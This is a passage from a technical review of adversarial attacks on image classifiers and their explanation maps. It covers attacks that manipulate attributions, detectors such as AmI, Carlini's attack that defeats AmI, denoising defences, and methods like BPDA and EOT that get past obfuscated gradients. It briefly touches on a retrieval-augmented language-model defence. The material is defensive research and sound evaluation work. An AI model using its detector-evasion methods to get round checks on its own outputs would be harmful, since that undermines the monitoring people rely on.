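If two pixels contribute 6 together and nothing separately, this measure gives 6, so it detects the kind of pair that Wang and colleagues' definition misses. The order of an interaction is the number of pixels in S. Ren and colleagues compared clean and attacked images on several standard networks and found that attacks mainly changed high-order interactions, which involve most of the image. Low-order interactions changed little. In adversarially trained networks, the high-order interactions were more stable.

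The finding supports the objection, but the way it was measured made that result more likely. A low-order interaction involves only a few visible pixels, so masking the rest of the image also hides nearly all of the perturbation, leaving little to change the output. Ren and colleagues' evidence that ordinary and adversarially trained networks differ is more convincing, because the masking was the same for both.

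Some attacks are concentrated enough that a list of image parts can explain the misclassification. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) starts from the hypothesis that a small number of features with high attributions cause the wrong decision, and illustrates it with a patch. A patch can therefore need a different kind of explanation from an invisible perturbation spread over the whole image.

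Even complete knowledge of a classifier may not determine a single list of the features that matter. Suppose that, within a given budget, an attacker can flip the label by changing features 1 and 2 together or features 2 and 3 together, and that every successful attack includes one of these pairs. A defender could prevent every attack by holding feature 2 fixed, or by holding features 1 and 3 fixed. Neither set contains an unnecessary feature, so both are correct answers.

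*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves that the minimal sets of features that guarantee a decision are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every minimal set an attacker could use to change it. A list of pixels is therefore more informative if it comes with a statement of what it guarantees, such as "restoring these pixels brings back the correct label". Anyone with the original image can check that statement by restoring the pixels and rerunning the classifier.

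The most useful explanation may also lie inside the network. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations look like noise because they act on many internal features that are unrelated except that they overlap with the feature under attack. If so, even a perfect map of the pixels responsible for the error would look meaningless. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) studies typographic attacks, in which someone adds misleading text to an image. It identifies a circuit, a set of connected components in the network that carries the attack. It uses pairs of clean and attacked images to compute how the text shifts each component's activity, and uses these shifts to steer the circuit. The text's location is already visible in the image, and the circuit shows how the text affects the decision.

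## Attacks that change the explanation but not the prediction

An attacker can change an attribution map almost completely without changing the classifier's output, so anyone who uses the map to trace an error has to assume that nobody has tampered with it.

An attack can change a gradient-based explanation without changing the output, even for a function of two inputs. For example, a ReLU network can compute f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). At (1.01, 1), the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so a saliency map gives all the importance to x₁. Lowering x₁ by 0.01 and raising x₂ by 0.01 leaves the output at 1.01 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the map now gives all the importance to x₂.

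Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) change just as abruptly, from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01). Checking completeness does not reveal the change, because the attributions add up to 1.01 both times. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how, in general, a ReLU network's output changes gradually but its gradient jumps when an input crosses from one linear piece of the network to the next.

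### Small changes that scramble a map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for such changes in photographs. Their attack searches for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged predicted class

where I is the map, scaled so that its values sum to 1, and D measures how much two maps differ. They tried three goals:

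- The top-k attack lowers the importance of the k pixels that originally ranked highest.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of gravity as far as possible.
- The targeted attack raises the importance of a region the attacker picks. In one photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck.

Each attack takes 300 small steps along the sign of a gradient, much like projected gradient descent. The gradient it needs is the derivative of the map, which for a gradient map means a second derivative of the class score. In a ReLU network that is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore replaces each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, then tests the finished image on the original network. The usual replacement is the softplus function,

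softplus_β(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

which gets closer to the ReLU as β grows.

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. Every image kept its label, and the network's confidence barely changed. When they randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 brightness steps, the old and new explanation maps shared fewer than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels on average. The top-k and mass-centre attacks were far more effective than this random noise.

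The effect of noise was less visible than one would expect from the 30% figure, because noise mostly changed the importance of small patches and left the overall shape of the maps intact. The mass-centre attack caused the most visible changes, although it did no better than the top-k attack when measured by shared pixels. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack.

The same weakness affects influence functions, which explain a prediction by finding the training images that affected it most. In a test with 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after a perturbation of 8 brightness steps.

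### Making a map match a chosen target

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose what the new map looks like. Given a target map hᵗ, they adjust the image x′ to

minimise ‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation method and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. The number γ sets the balance between them.

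They applied the attack to six methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, a variant of backpropagation. For each method, they ran it on 100 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, using the map of another randomly chosen photograph as the target. In one example, the attack gave a photograph of a dog the explanation map of a photograph of a cat. In another, it changed the map into a line of text that said the map had been manipulated.

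The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets on all three similarity measures, and the images still looked like the originals. No label changed, and the attack also met the much stricter condition of keeping the whole vector of class probabilities nearly constant, with a median change of around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other networks.

An attacker who controls the model can alter its weights instead of the image. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned ImageNet networks until their explanation maps were misleading across the whole validation set. Accuracy fell by about 2%.

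### Curvature and the limit it sets

Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. For max(x₁, x₂) = 1.01, the surface is a line with a right-angled corner at (1.01, 1.01). The two points in the example lie on either side of the corner, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn. Let n(x) be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let x and x′ be nearby inputs with exactly the same output. In a network with softplus units, and as long as the gradient doesn't get too close to zero,

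‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d(x, x′) ≤ βC d(x, x′)

Here λ_max is the curvature of the surface where it bends most sharply, and C depends on the network's weights. The distance d is measured along the surface. Around the corner, d is 0.02, while the straight-line distance is 0.014. On a strongly folded surface the difference can be much larger, so d can be large even for two almost identical images.

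A follow-up allows the output to change slightly. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. If its norm never exceeds H*, then

‖∇g(x) − ∇g(x′)‖ ≤ H* × (length of the path from x to x′)

The two-input function shows the effect of β. With a softplus in place of the ReLU, the norm of the Hessian is at most β/2. For β = 10, a move of 0.014 can therefore change the gradient by at most 0.071, and the gradient does change by that much, from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525). For β = 1,000, the bound is 7.1, and the gradient shifts almost completely from one input to the other, as it did with the ReLU.

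In a deep network, the bound contains products of the weight norms of all the layers. These products can be enormous, as they are for the layer limits Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet, so the guarantee is probably too loose to certify any particular map. But the bound also depends on two things a developer can change, the sharpness of the activation function and the size of the weights.

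High input dimension also makes explanations easier to change. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a score S = g(w·x), where g is a smooth curve. A perturbation δ changes the gradient by a relative amount of (w·δ) g″/g′. With δ = ε sign(w), this grows with the number of inputs, for the same reason that the fast gradient sign method works. In this model, the δ that changes the map most also changes the score most, so an attacker can't easily change one without the other. In deeper networks, the two directions differ. Ghorbani and colleagues compared them on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be at right angles.

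### Fooling the classifier and its explanation together

An ordinary attack often leaves a trace, because the map for the wrong label looks odd to someone who checks it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, designed an attack that changes the label and controls the map as well:

minimise loss(f(x), c) + λ‖m(x) − mᵗ‖², subject to ‖x − x⁰‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker chooses both the wrong class c and the target map mᵗ. To avoid suspicion, the attacker can use the map of the original image x⁰ as the target.

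The attack was tested on four kinds of explanation: plain gradients, class activation maps (CAM), a mask found by a separate search for each image (MASK), and a second network trained to predict such masks (RTS). On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks, it produced the chosen wrong label 96% to 100% of the time, about as often as projected gradient descent. The Jaccard index, which measures overlap between the new maps and the originals, was above 0.5 for every method. For RTS it was 0.93, compared with 0.29 after an ordinary attack. On a competition-winning classifier of skin lesions, the index exceeded 0.62 for all four methods.

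An index of 0.5 is a modest standard, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share two thirds of their area. A stronger test is whether the attacker can impose a map unrelated to the image. Zhang and colleagues used a randomly placed patch as the target and measured the average difference per pixel on ResNet-50:

| Explanation | Distance to the attacker's target | Distance to the original map |
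|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| CAM | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| MASK | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| RTS | 0.07 | 0.49 |

The label still changed in at least 99% of cases. The plain gradient gave the attacker the least control, perhaps because the attack uses the gradient to change the label and can't easily do so without also changing the gradient. Zhang and colleagues support this idea with a proof about integrated gradients. If the original image serves as the baseline, the attributions must sum to the change in output, so the map can't stay empty while the output changes. This constraint is weak, however, because a change of 0.9 in probability, spread evenly over 150,528 input values, is only about 0.000006 per value.

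An image that fooled one explanation method rarely fooled another. Images made to preserve the RTS map changed it by only 0.01, but they changed the CAM map by 0.17, not much less than the 0.22 caused by an ordinary attack. A defender could therefore compare several kinds of map. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the maps may disagree even for harmless images, and that an attacker who knows about the defence can target all of them at once.

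They also retrained RTS to produce different maps for attacked images than for the originals, which made the attacks visible again with little effect on ordinary images. A developer who wants to prevent the manipulations of Ghorbani and Dombrowski instead needs a map that stays the same. Nielsen and colleagues combine the two requirements. They say a map should change when a small change to the image affects the decision, and stay the same when it doesn't.

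### Smoother networks and more stable maps

The repair that takes the least computation smooths the explanation and leaves the classifier unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map from a copy of the classifier in which softplus units with β around 1 replace the ReLUs. This largely recovered the original maps from manipulated images. For a network with one layer, they prove that the smoothed map matches SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise and unlimited samples. Computing the smoothed map takes one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but with less success.

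Other repairs change how the network is trained. In their 2020 study, Dombrowski and colleagues combined weight decay, which keeps the weights small, with softplus units and a penalty on the squared norm of the Hessian. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per input value, so they estimated its norm by drawing a random vector v, computing v·∇g with one backward pass, and differentiating the result with another.

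They measured the correlation between the maps of CIFAR-10 images before and after adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range:

| Explanation | Ordinary network | With all three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

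Moderate settings lowered accuracy only slightly, and some weight decay improved it. Strong weight decay, a very small β or a heavy Hessian penalty lowered it more. The noise was random, so the table doesn't show how well the networks' maps would withstand a deliberate attack.

A small Hessian can also be misleading. Halving all of a network's scores halves both the gradient and the Hessian, but the map looks the same after rescaling. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore divides the norm of the Hessian by that of the gradient. It also argues that penalties computed at the training images don't control curvature anywhere else, so it derives a bound on the whole network's curvature from its individual layers.

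*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) widens the gaps between features' importance scores without trying to change curvature. If two features have scores of 0.50 and 0.49, a tiny change can swap their ranks, but scores of 0.80 and 0.20 are much harder to swap. Another method, IG-NORM, penalises the difference between the integrated gradients of an image and those of a perturbed copy.

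### Stability from a large learning rate

Penalizing derivatives slows training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) get a similar benefit from ordinary training with a larger learning rate η, the size of each training step.

Suppose the loss near its minimum is aw²/2 for a single weight w. Each training step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.1, w reaches zero in one step in a gentle valley with a = 10, but doubles its distance from the minimum at every step in a steep one with a = 30. Large steps therefore favour regions where the loss is flat with respect to the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that this flatness carries over to the input, under assumptions that include training close to convergence and a condition on how the layers respond to the learning rate.

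The comparison of methods used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Sensitivity is the largest difference an attacker can create between two maps scaled to length 1, minus a penalty for changing the output. Two such maps at right angles differ by 1.41.

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy, sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy, sensitivity |
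|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77%, 0.61 | 67%, 0.11 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75%, 0.10 | 63%, 0.07 |
| Smooth activations added after training | 10%, 0.00 | 59%, 0.06 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84%, 0.11 | 74%, 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78%, 0.21 | 68%, 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83%, 0.10 | 73%, 0.07 |

The gradient penalty gave slightly higher accuracy than the large learning rate but made training about four times slower, while the large learning rate added no training time. Since the large learning rate is just ordinary training with bigger steps, its higher accuracy than the baseline suggests that the baseline's learning rate was poorly suited to the task. The transformer already had little sensitivity to remove.

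Smoothing ResNet-50 after training reduced its accuracy to chance. Dombrowski and colleagues use the smoothed copy only to compute the explanation map, so their classifier keeps its accuracy. But if the copy can no longer classify images, it is hard to see why its gradient should explain the original's decisions. They may have avoided this problem by using a different β.

The sensitivity figures may also be too low for networks with ReLUs. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the logarithm of the class probability instead of the score, which gives their attack a usable second derivative without replacing the ReLUs. That derivative reflects the curvature of the softmax but not the corners where ReLUs switch on and off, which the attack on max(x₁, x₂) exploits.

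Large learning rates can make gradient maps more stable, but this benefit often doesn't extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights, which can become more fragile. For each token, softmax attention distributes a total weight of 1 over all the tokens. An attacker can't change much if the layer can only spread this weight almost evenly, but if the layer can put 99% on one token, an attacker may be able to move that 99% to another. Large learning rates make such concentration possible.

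Replacing softmax with a form of attention whose weights don't have to sum to 1 restored the benefit in the experiments. But the result depended heavily on the activation function, and the weights of pretrained transformers can't be reused with this attention. Mehrpanah and colleagues present the replacement as a test of their explanation, not a finished solution.

### Whether the map or the model is at fault

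Researchers disagree about what fragile maps show. Nielsen and colleagues call insensitivity to minor changes a crucial property of any explanation method, which makes fragility a defect of the method. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones, because without robustness several explanations can fit the same behaviour.

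Ghorbani and colleagues reject this reading of their own results. A gradient map describes the network's sensitivity at a single input, and the maps for the original and perturbed images are both correct. They differ because the network's slope differs between the two inputs. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that a changed map may reflect a real change in how the model reached its answer. An unchanged label is weak evidence against this, since a two-class model that chose labels at random would keep the same label half the time.

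The point about labels applies less strongly to the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, which kept all the class probabilities nearly constant. But the same output can still come from different input features. In the two-input example, the output of 1.01 comes from x₁ at one point and from x₂ at the other, and the gradient is correct at both points.

This defence works for the plain gradient, which is correct by definition. It doesn't cover guided backpropagation or LRP with the positive-weights rule. Neither computes the derivative of the score, so their maps could be wrong for both images.

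Fragility also depends on what an explanation measures. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values in the two-input example are 0.51 and 0.50 before the change, and 0.50 and 0.51 after it. They barely change because they depend only on the function's outputs at four points, and those outputs change gradually. The function is the same, so its slope alone can't account for an unstable map.

Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is good either. A method that returned the same picture for every image would be stable. In the noise test, LRP and guided backpropagation produced the most stable maps. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when the weights were randomised, and Sixt and colleagues found that maps from LRP's positive-weights rule barely changed with the choice of class. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and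 Interpretable Models* (2026) makes the related objection to training for stable attributions that a very stable map can still point to a misleading region.

Deletion tests can't easily settle a particular case, because the result depends on how they alter the input. Ju and colleagues could make any of three attribution methods for text score best by changing the alteration.

For the two-input function at (1.01, 1), the gradient implies that lowering x₁ by 0.51 would lower the output by 0.51. The output falls by only 0.01, because x₂ determines the output once x₁ drops below 1. The gradient is exact for decreases in x₁ of up to 0.01 but inaccurate for larger ones, so a reader needs to know this distance as well as the map.

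## Detecting and cleaning adversarial inputs

An ordinary attack usually changes a classifier's attribution map as well as its label, so a program could detect the attack by checking the map. Other defences try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Researchers have reported high success rates for both approaches, but many of these defences failed in more careful tests.

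### Masking the highest attributions

If a few pixels with high attributions cause an adversarial error, as *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* supposes, hiding them should undo the attack. An ordinary photograph should keep its label because plenty of evidence remains. The test works as follows:

1. Compute integrated gradients for the predicted class, for example with a black image as the baseline.
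2. Rank the pixels that have positive attributions.
3. Set a small share of the top pixels to their baseline values and run the classifier again.
4. If the label changes, treat the image as adversarial. Otherwise mask more pixels, up to a chosen limit.

The table gives the share of images whose label changed. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack both search for very small perturbations that change the label.

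| Attack | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 33% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 72% | 71% to 76% |
| Projected gradient descent | 68% | 71% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53% | 97% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |

Adversarial patches were the easiest to detect. Masking 0.4% of the pixels changed the label of at least 98% of the images with a successful patch, and most of the masked pixels lay inside the patch.

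The false alarms in the first row of the table are the main obstacle to using this method as a detector. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 ImageNet photographs are adversarial. At the best detection rate in the table, the detector would catch 97 of them but also flag about 3,270 ordinary photographs. A smaller mask gives fewer false alarms, but masking only 0.1% of the pixels still changed the label of 18% of ordinary photographs.

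The high rates for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet may also have little to do with attribution. These attacks often push an image barely past the decision boundary, where many kinds of disturbance could change the label back. Masking randomly chosen pixels would have tested this.

The study argues that an attacker would have to fool the classifier and the attribution method at the same time, and that existing attacks could not do this. But it used only attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Zhang and colleagues had already changed predicted labels while keeping several kinds of attribution map close to the original, although integrated gradients was not one of them.

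### Learning what normal gradients look like

A detector can also learn what a classifier's explanations normally look like and flag unusual ones. Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, did this for handwritten digits. They computed the input gradient of the predicted class's score for every training image and grouped the resulting maps by predicted digit. For each digit they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a map of 784 values to 64 numbers and learns to reconstruct the map from them. Training uses only normal maps, so it requires no adversarial examples, and the autoencoder should reconstruct unusual maps badly. The detector flags an image when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

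Ko and Lim measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gives a larger error than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the average AUC was 0.958 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.994 for projected gradient descent.

Digits are a favourable case because gradient maps for images of the same digit resemble each other far more than the maps of different photographs do. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise alone can change which pixels rank highest in the map of an ImageNet photograph, so a detector of unusual maps might flag an unattacked but grainy photograph. The attackers in Ko and Lim's experiment knew the classifier but did not try to keep the gradient map normal.

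### Attribute-steered detection and its re-evaluation

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, looked for signs of an attack inside a face-recognition network. In their detector, called AmI, an "attribute" is a part of the face such as the nose, not an attribution score. They reasoned that a network should recognise a person by such parts, and that an adversarial image must work through neurons that respond to something else. AmI finds the neurons for each part and then tests whether the decision depends on them:

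1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and list the neurons whose activity changes by more than the median for their layer.
2. Copy the original nose onto other faces, and list the neurons whose activity changes by no more than the median.
3. Keep the neurons on both lists as "witnesses" for the nose. Ten photographs are enough to find them, and each part of the face has fewer than 20 witnesses per layer.
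4. Build a second version of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens other highly active neurons.
5. Flag a photograph if the two versions name different people.

Tao and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, with 100 adversarial images for each setting. AmI detected 94% of these images on average and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector, compares an image's labels before and after simplifying its colours and smoothing it. It detected 55% of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the ordinary ones.

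The paper's own breakdown of AmI's results casts some doubt on the explanation for its success. Weakening the non-witness neurons alone detected about 89% of attacks on average. Strengthening the witnesses alone detected fewer than a fifth of the attacks that used patches or printed glasses. AmI may therefore work mainly because adversarial labels are easy to disturb, whether or not the decision depends on the wrong parts of a face.

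*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) shows that the AmI detector is not robust. Carlini computed perturbations for the original network, without using the detector's gradients, and repeated the attempt until the original network and AmI's modified version made the same mistake. The attack succeeded on every image and reduced AmI's detection rate to 0%, below its false alarm rate on ordinary photographs. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the usual limit.

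The attack took a median of 25 attempts per image, so AmI rejected most attempts, which helps reconcile the result with the 94% that Tao and colleagues measured. But an attacker who has a copy of the detector can discard the failures in private and submit only an image that passes, so a high rejection rate per attempt gives little security. Carlini expected an attack designed around the detector to be much more efficient. He urged researchers to find out why an attack fails before they credit the defence, since the attack may have been poor.

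Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, later reopened the case. They traced much of AmI's behaviour to one setting, β, which controls how much the second network strengthens a witness. If a witness has activity v, its new activity is

v′ = v × (2.15 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activity in the layer. For a witness three standard deviations above the minimum, the published value β = 60 multiplies its activity by 1.20, while β = 5 multiplies it by 1.60.

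With β = 60, Ma and Ye detected only 19% and 40% of patch attacks in two settings where Tao and colleagues had reported 97% and 98%. To reproduce the original rates exactly, Ma and Ye had to choose different values of β, from 8 to 19, for different attacks, but a defender doesn't know in advance which attack to prepare for.

They also reran Carlini's attack code and found that β = 5 caught every image that had fooled the original network. Their full counts are less encouraging:

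| Result | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network correct, not flagged | 4,241 | 437 |
| Original network correct, flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
| Original network fooled, flagged | 10 | 1,320 |
| Original network fooled, missed | 3 | 0 |

With β = 5, AmI flagged 92% of the attack images that had failed to fool the original network. Its false alarm rate on ordinary photographs could be lower. Still, a detector that flags nearly every image will also catch nearly every attack. Ma and Ye found that the results also changed with the operating system and software framework, though they compared only a handful of images.

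### Cleaning an image patch by patch

A defence can clean images without detecting which ones are adversarial, but it has to remove nearly all of the perturbation. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how much must be removed by giving the defender exact knowledge of the perturbation, which a real defender would not have. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs with the fast gradient sign method, which cut a network's accuracy from 79% to 11% at a budget of 8 brightness steps. Removing a random 80% of the perturbation raised accuracy only to 17%.

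The linear account of adversarial examples predicts roughly this result. If every pixel contributes a little, changing a fifth of the pixels by 8 steps has about the same effect as changing all of them by 1.6 steps. In the same experiments, changing every pixel by one step already lowered accuracy to 16.4%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel (2018), in *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks*, rebuild the image from clean pieces instead of trying to subtract the perturbation. Their method, D3, has three steps:

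1. Divide the image into overlapping square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Approximate each patch by a weighted sum of a few entries from dictionaries built from clean images. The algorithm picks the entry that matches best, subtracts it, and matches what is left.
3. Put the patches back together, averaging the pixels where they overlap.

D3 uses a saliency map to build the dictionaries. It samples patches more often from places where the input gradient is large, so that the dictionaries preserve details that matter to the classifier. This improved accuracy by 4% over random sampling.

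A small perturbation should often leave the choice of entries unchanged and so mostly disappear from the rebuilt image. If κ entries describe a patch of P by P pixels, the rebuilt patch can vary locally in only κ directions instead of P². A theoretical result that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cite suggests that the smallest successful perturbation could then grow by a factor of up to P/√κ, which is 8 when P = 16 and κ = 4. This ideal figure assumes that patches don't overlap and that the perturbation is too small to change which entries the algorithm picks.

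They tested D3 on ImageNet with perturbations whose ℓ2 length was 6% of the image's. These are the accuracies for a dictionary size of 10,000 and κ = 4:

| What the attacker knows | No attack | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the weights nor the defence | 69.0% | 64.8% | 67.1% |
| The weights only | 69.0% | 64.4% | 67.1% |
| The weights and the defence, which makes random choices | 68.2% | 34.3% | 56.9% |

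In the last row, D3 has the extra protection of using a random fifth of each dictionary and choosing at random between the two best matches. Without these random choices, an attacker who knew the defence reduced accuracy to 13.0% with DeepFool, only slightly above the 9.2% of an undefended network. D3 was therefore very effective against attackers who didn't know about it, but much of its protection depended on secrecy.

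*A divide-and-conquer reconstruction method for defending against adversarial example attacks* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides the cleaning by type of attack. A classifier identifies the attack from the image's high-frequency content, its finest detail, and passes the image to a reconstruction network trained for that attack. The paper reports better results than leading methods that use one network for all attacks. The weak point is the classifier, which could send an image to the wrong network if the attack is new or imitates the fine detail of another.

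*Divide and Conquer* builds on diffusion-based purification, which adds random noise to an image to drown out the perturbation and then uses a generative model to remove the noise. Adding the same amount of noise to every pixel also damages those that need no cleaning, so the method uses information about how the network interprets the image to decide where to add more.

### How defences mask gradients

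Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted D3 to be non-differentiable so that an attacker could not backpropagate through it. A simpler defence shows why this gives little protection. If the four-input classifier with the score s = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 2 rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score, its gradient at (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes zero, because rounding is flat between its jumps. But the adversarial input (0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1) passes through the rounding unchanged, and its score is still −0.4. An attacker can find this input by ignoring the rounding step when computing the gradient, which gives (3, −1, 0.5, 0) again.

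Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, speak of obfuscated gradients when the design of a defence causes gradient masking. They describe three forms and a way around each:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable step or a numerical error. The attacker runs the defence as usual in the forward pass but replaces the troublesome step with a similar, differentiable one in the backward pass. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
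- *Stochastic gradients* vary because the defence makes random choices. The attacker averages over many of them, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). If a defence sets each of the four inputs to zero half of the time, a single gradient might be (0, −1, 0, 0), but the average approaches (1.5, −0.5, 0.25, 0), which has the right signs.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from defences that run many rounds of computation. If each of 100 rounds multiplies the derivative by 0.9, only about 0.003% of it is left. The attacker can search instead among inputs that the process leaves unchanged.

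Masking can also occur without anyone intending it, as with the flat gradients of the PDF detector. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
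- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

All five signs suggest that the attack's search is failing. A defence that shows none of them could still be masking its gradients.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks that stayed within each paper's own limits defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Without added adversarial training, five of the seven had an accuracy of 5% or less under these attacks. The other two defences used adversarial training.

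Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used BPDA in their white-box test of D3, but they don't describe averaging over the random choices. An attack that averaged over them might reduce accuracy below 34.3%.

### What an adequate test requires now

Defences kept failing after researchers knew about gradient masking. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks defeated ten earlier detectors and all thirteen defences tested in a later study, which covered work published between 2018 and 2020.

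An adaptive evaluation assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and can change strategy in response. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) applies this standard to a layered defence for language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The detectors in the first layer have published rules and fixed thresholds, so they do not mask gradients. An attacker could still defeat that layer just by reading its specification, so an adequate test must do more than rule out gradient masking.

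Attacks need enough iterations, suitable step sizes and a loss that matches the attacker's goal, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) points out. Evaluators must also check that the computed gradients are usable. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks that read voting ballots, although nobody had designed them to hide their gradients. The cause was the same rounding error that Croce and Hein had found in very confident networks.

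Their original loss requires the third-highest class score, which a two-class ballot reader doesn't have, so a modified version was used and solved the problem. For another network in the study, a larger budget did not always make the attack more successful, which is one of the five warning signs.

Evaluations of diffusion-based purification have a similar problem. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, some have used incorrect gradients because of how they differentiated through the many diffusion steps. Researchers have since released software that computes these gradients correctly.

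Comparing several kinds of attack can expose gradient masking that a single attack would miss. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that clean an image by compressing and rebuilding it. One compression model, Hyperprior, did well when the attacker computed gradients through the defence but failed against BPDA and black-box attacks. Models that produced more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under the adaptive attacks, which is better evidence of real robustness. However, at a budget of 16 brightness steps, attacks using an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than those using the true one, so these models may have some masking too.

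*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports the same comparison for a malware detector. Attacks succeeded 18.7% to 31.5% of the time without gradients and 31.2% to 37.2% with them. The paper presents this as a sign of genuine robustness. The results show that one warning sign was absent, but both kinds of attack might have been weak.

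A defence's worst result matters most, because an attacker can choose the method. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests a defence that distorts the gradient an attacker can estimate by querying a model. The study runs two adaptive attacks, expectation over transformation (EOT) and one that learns and exploits patterns in the defence, and reports whichever does better as its main result. The defence kept most of its effect, perhaps because EOT's averaging removes random noise but not a consistent error in direction. However, it protects only against attackers who estimate gradients from the model's scores, which someone with the weights or a good substitute model doesn't need to do.

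Testing more kinds of attack makes the worst case look much worse. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average robustness had improved. *Auto-ART* also reports that no single test procedure for gradient masking yet works across deterministic and randomised defences, models that handle several kinds of input, and AI agents.

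### Gradients that flag harmful prompts

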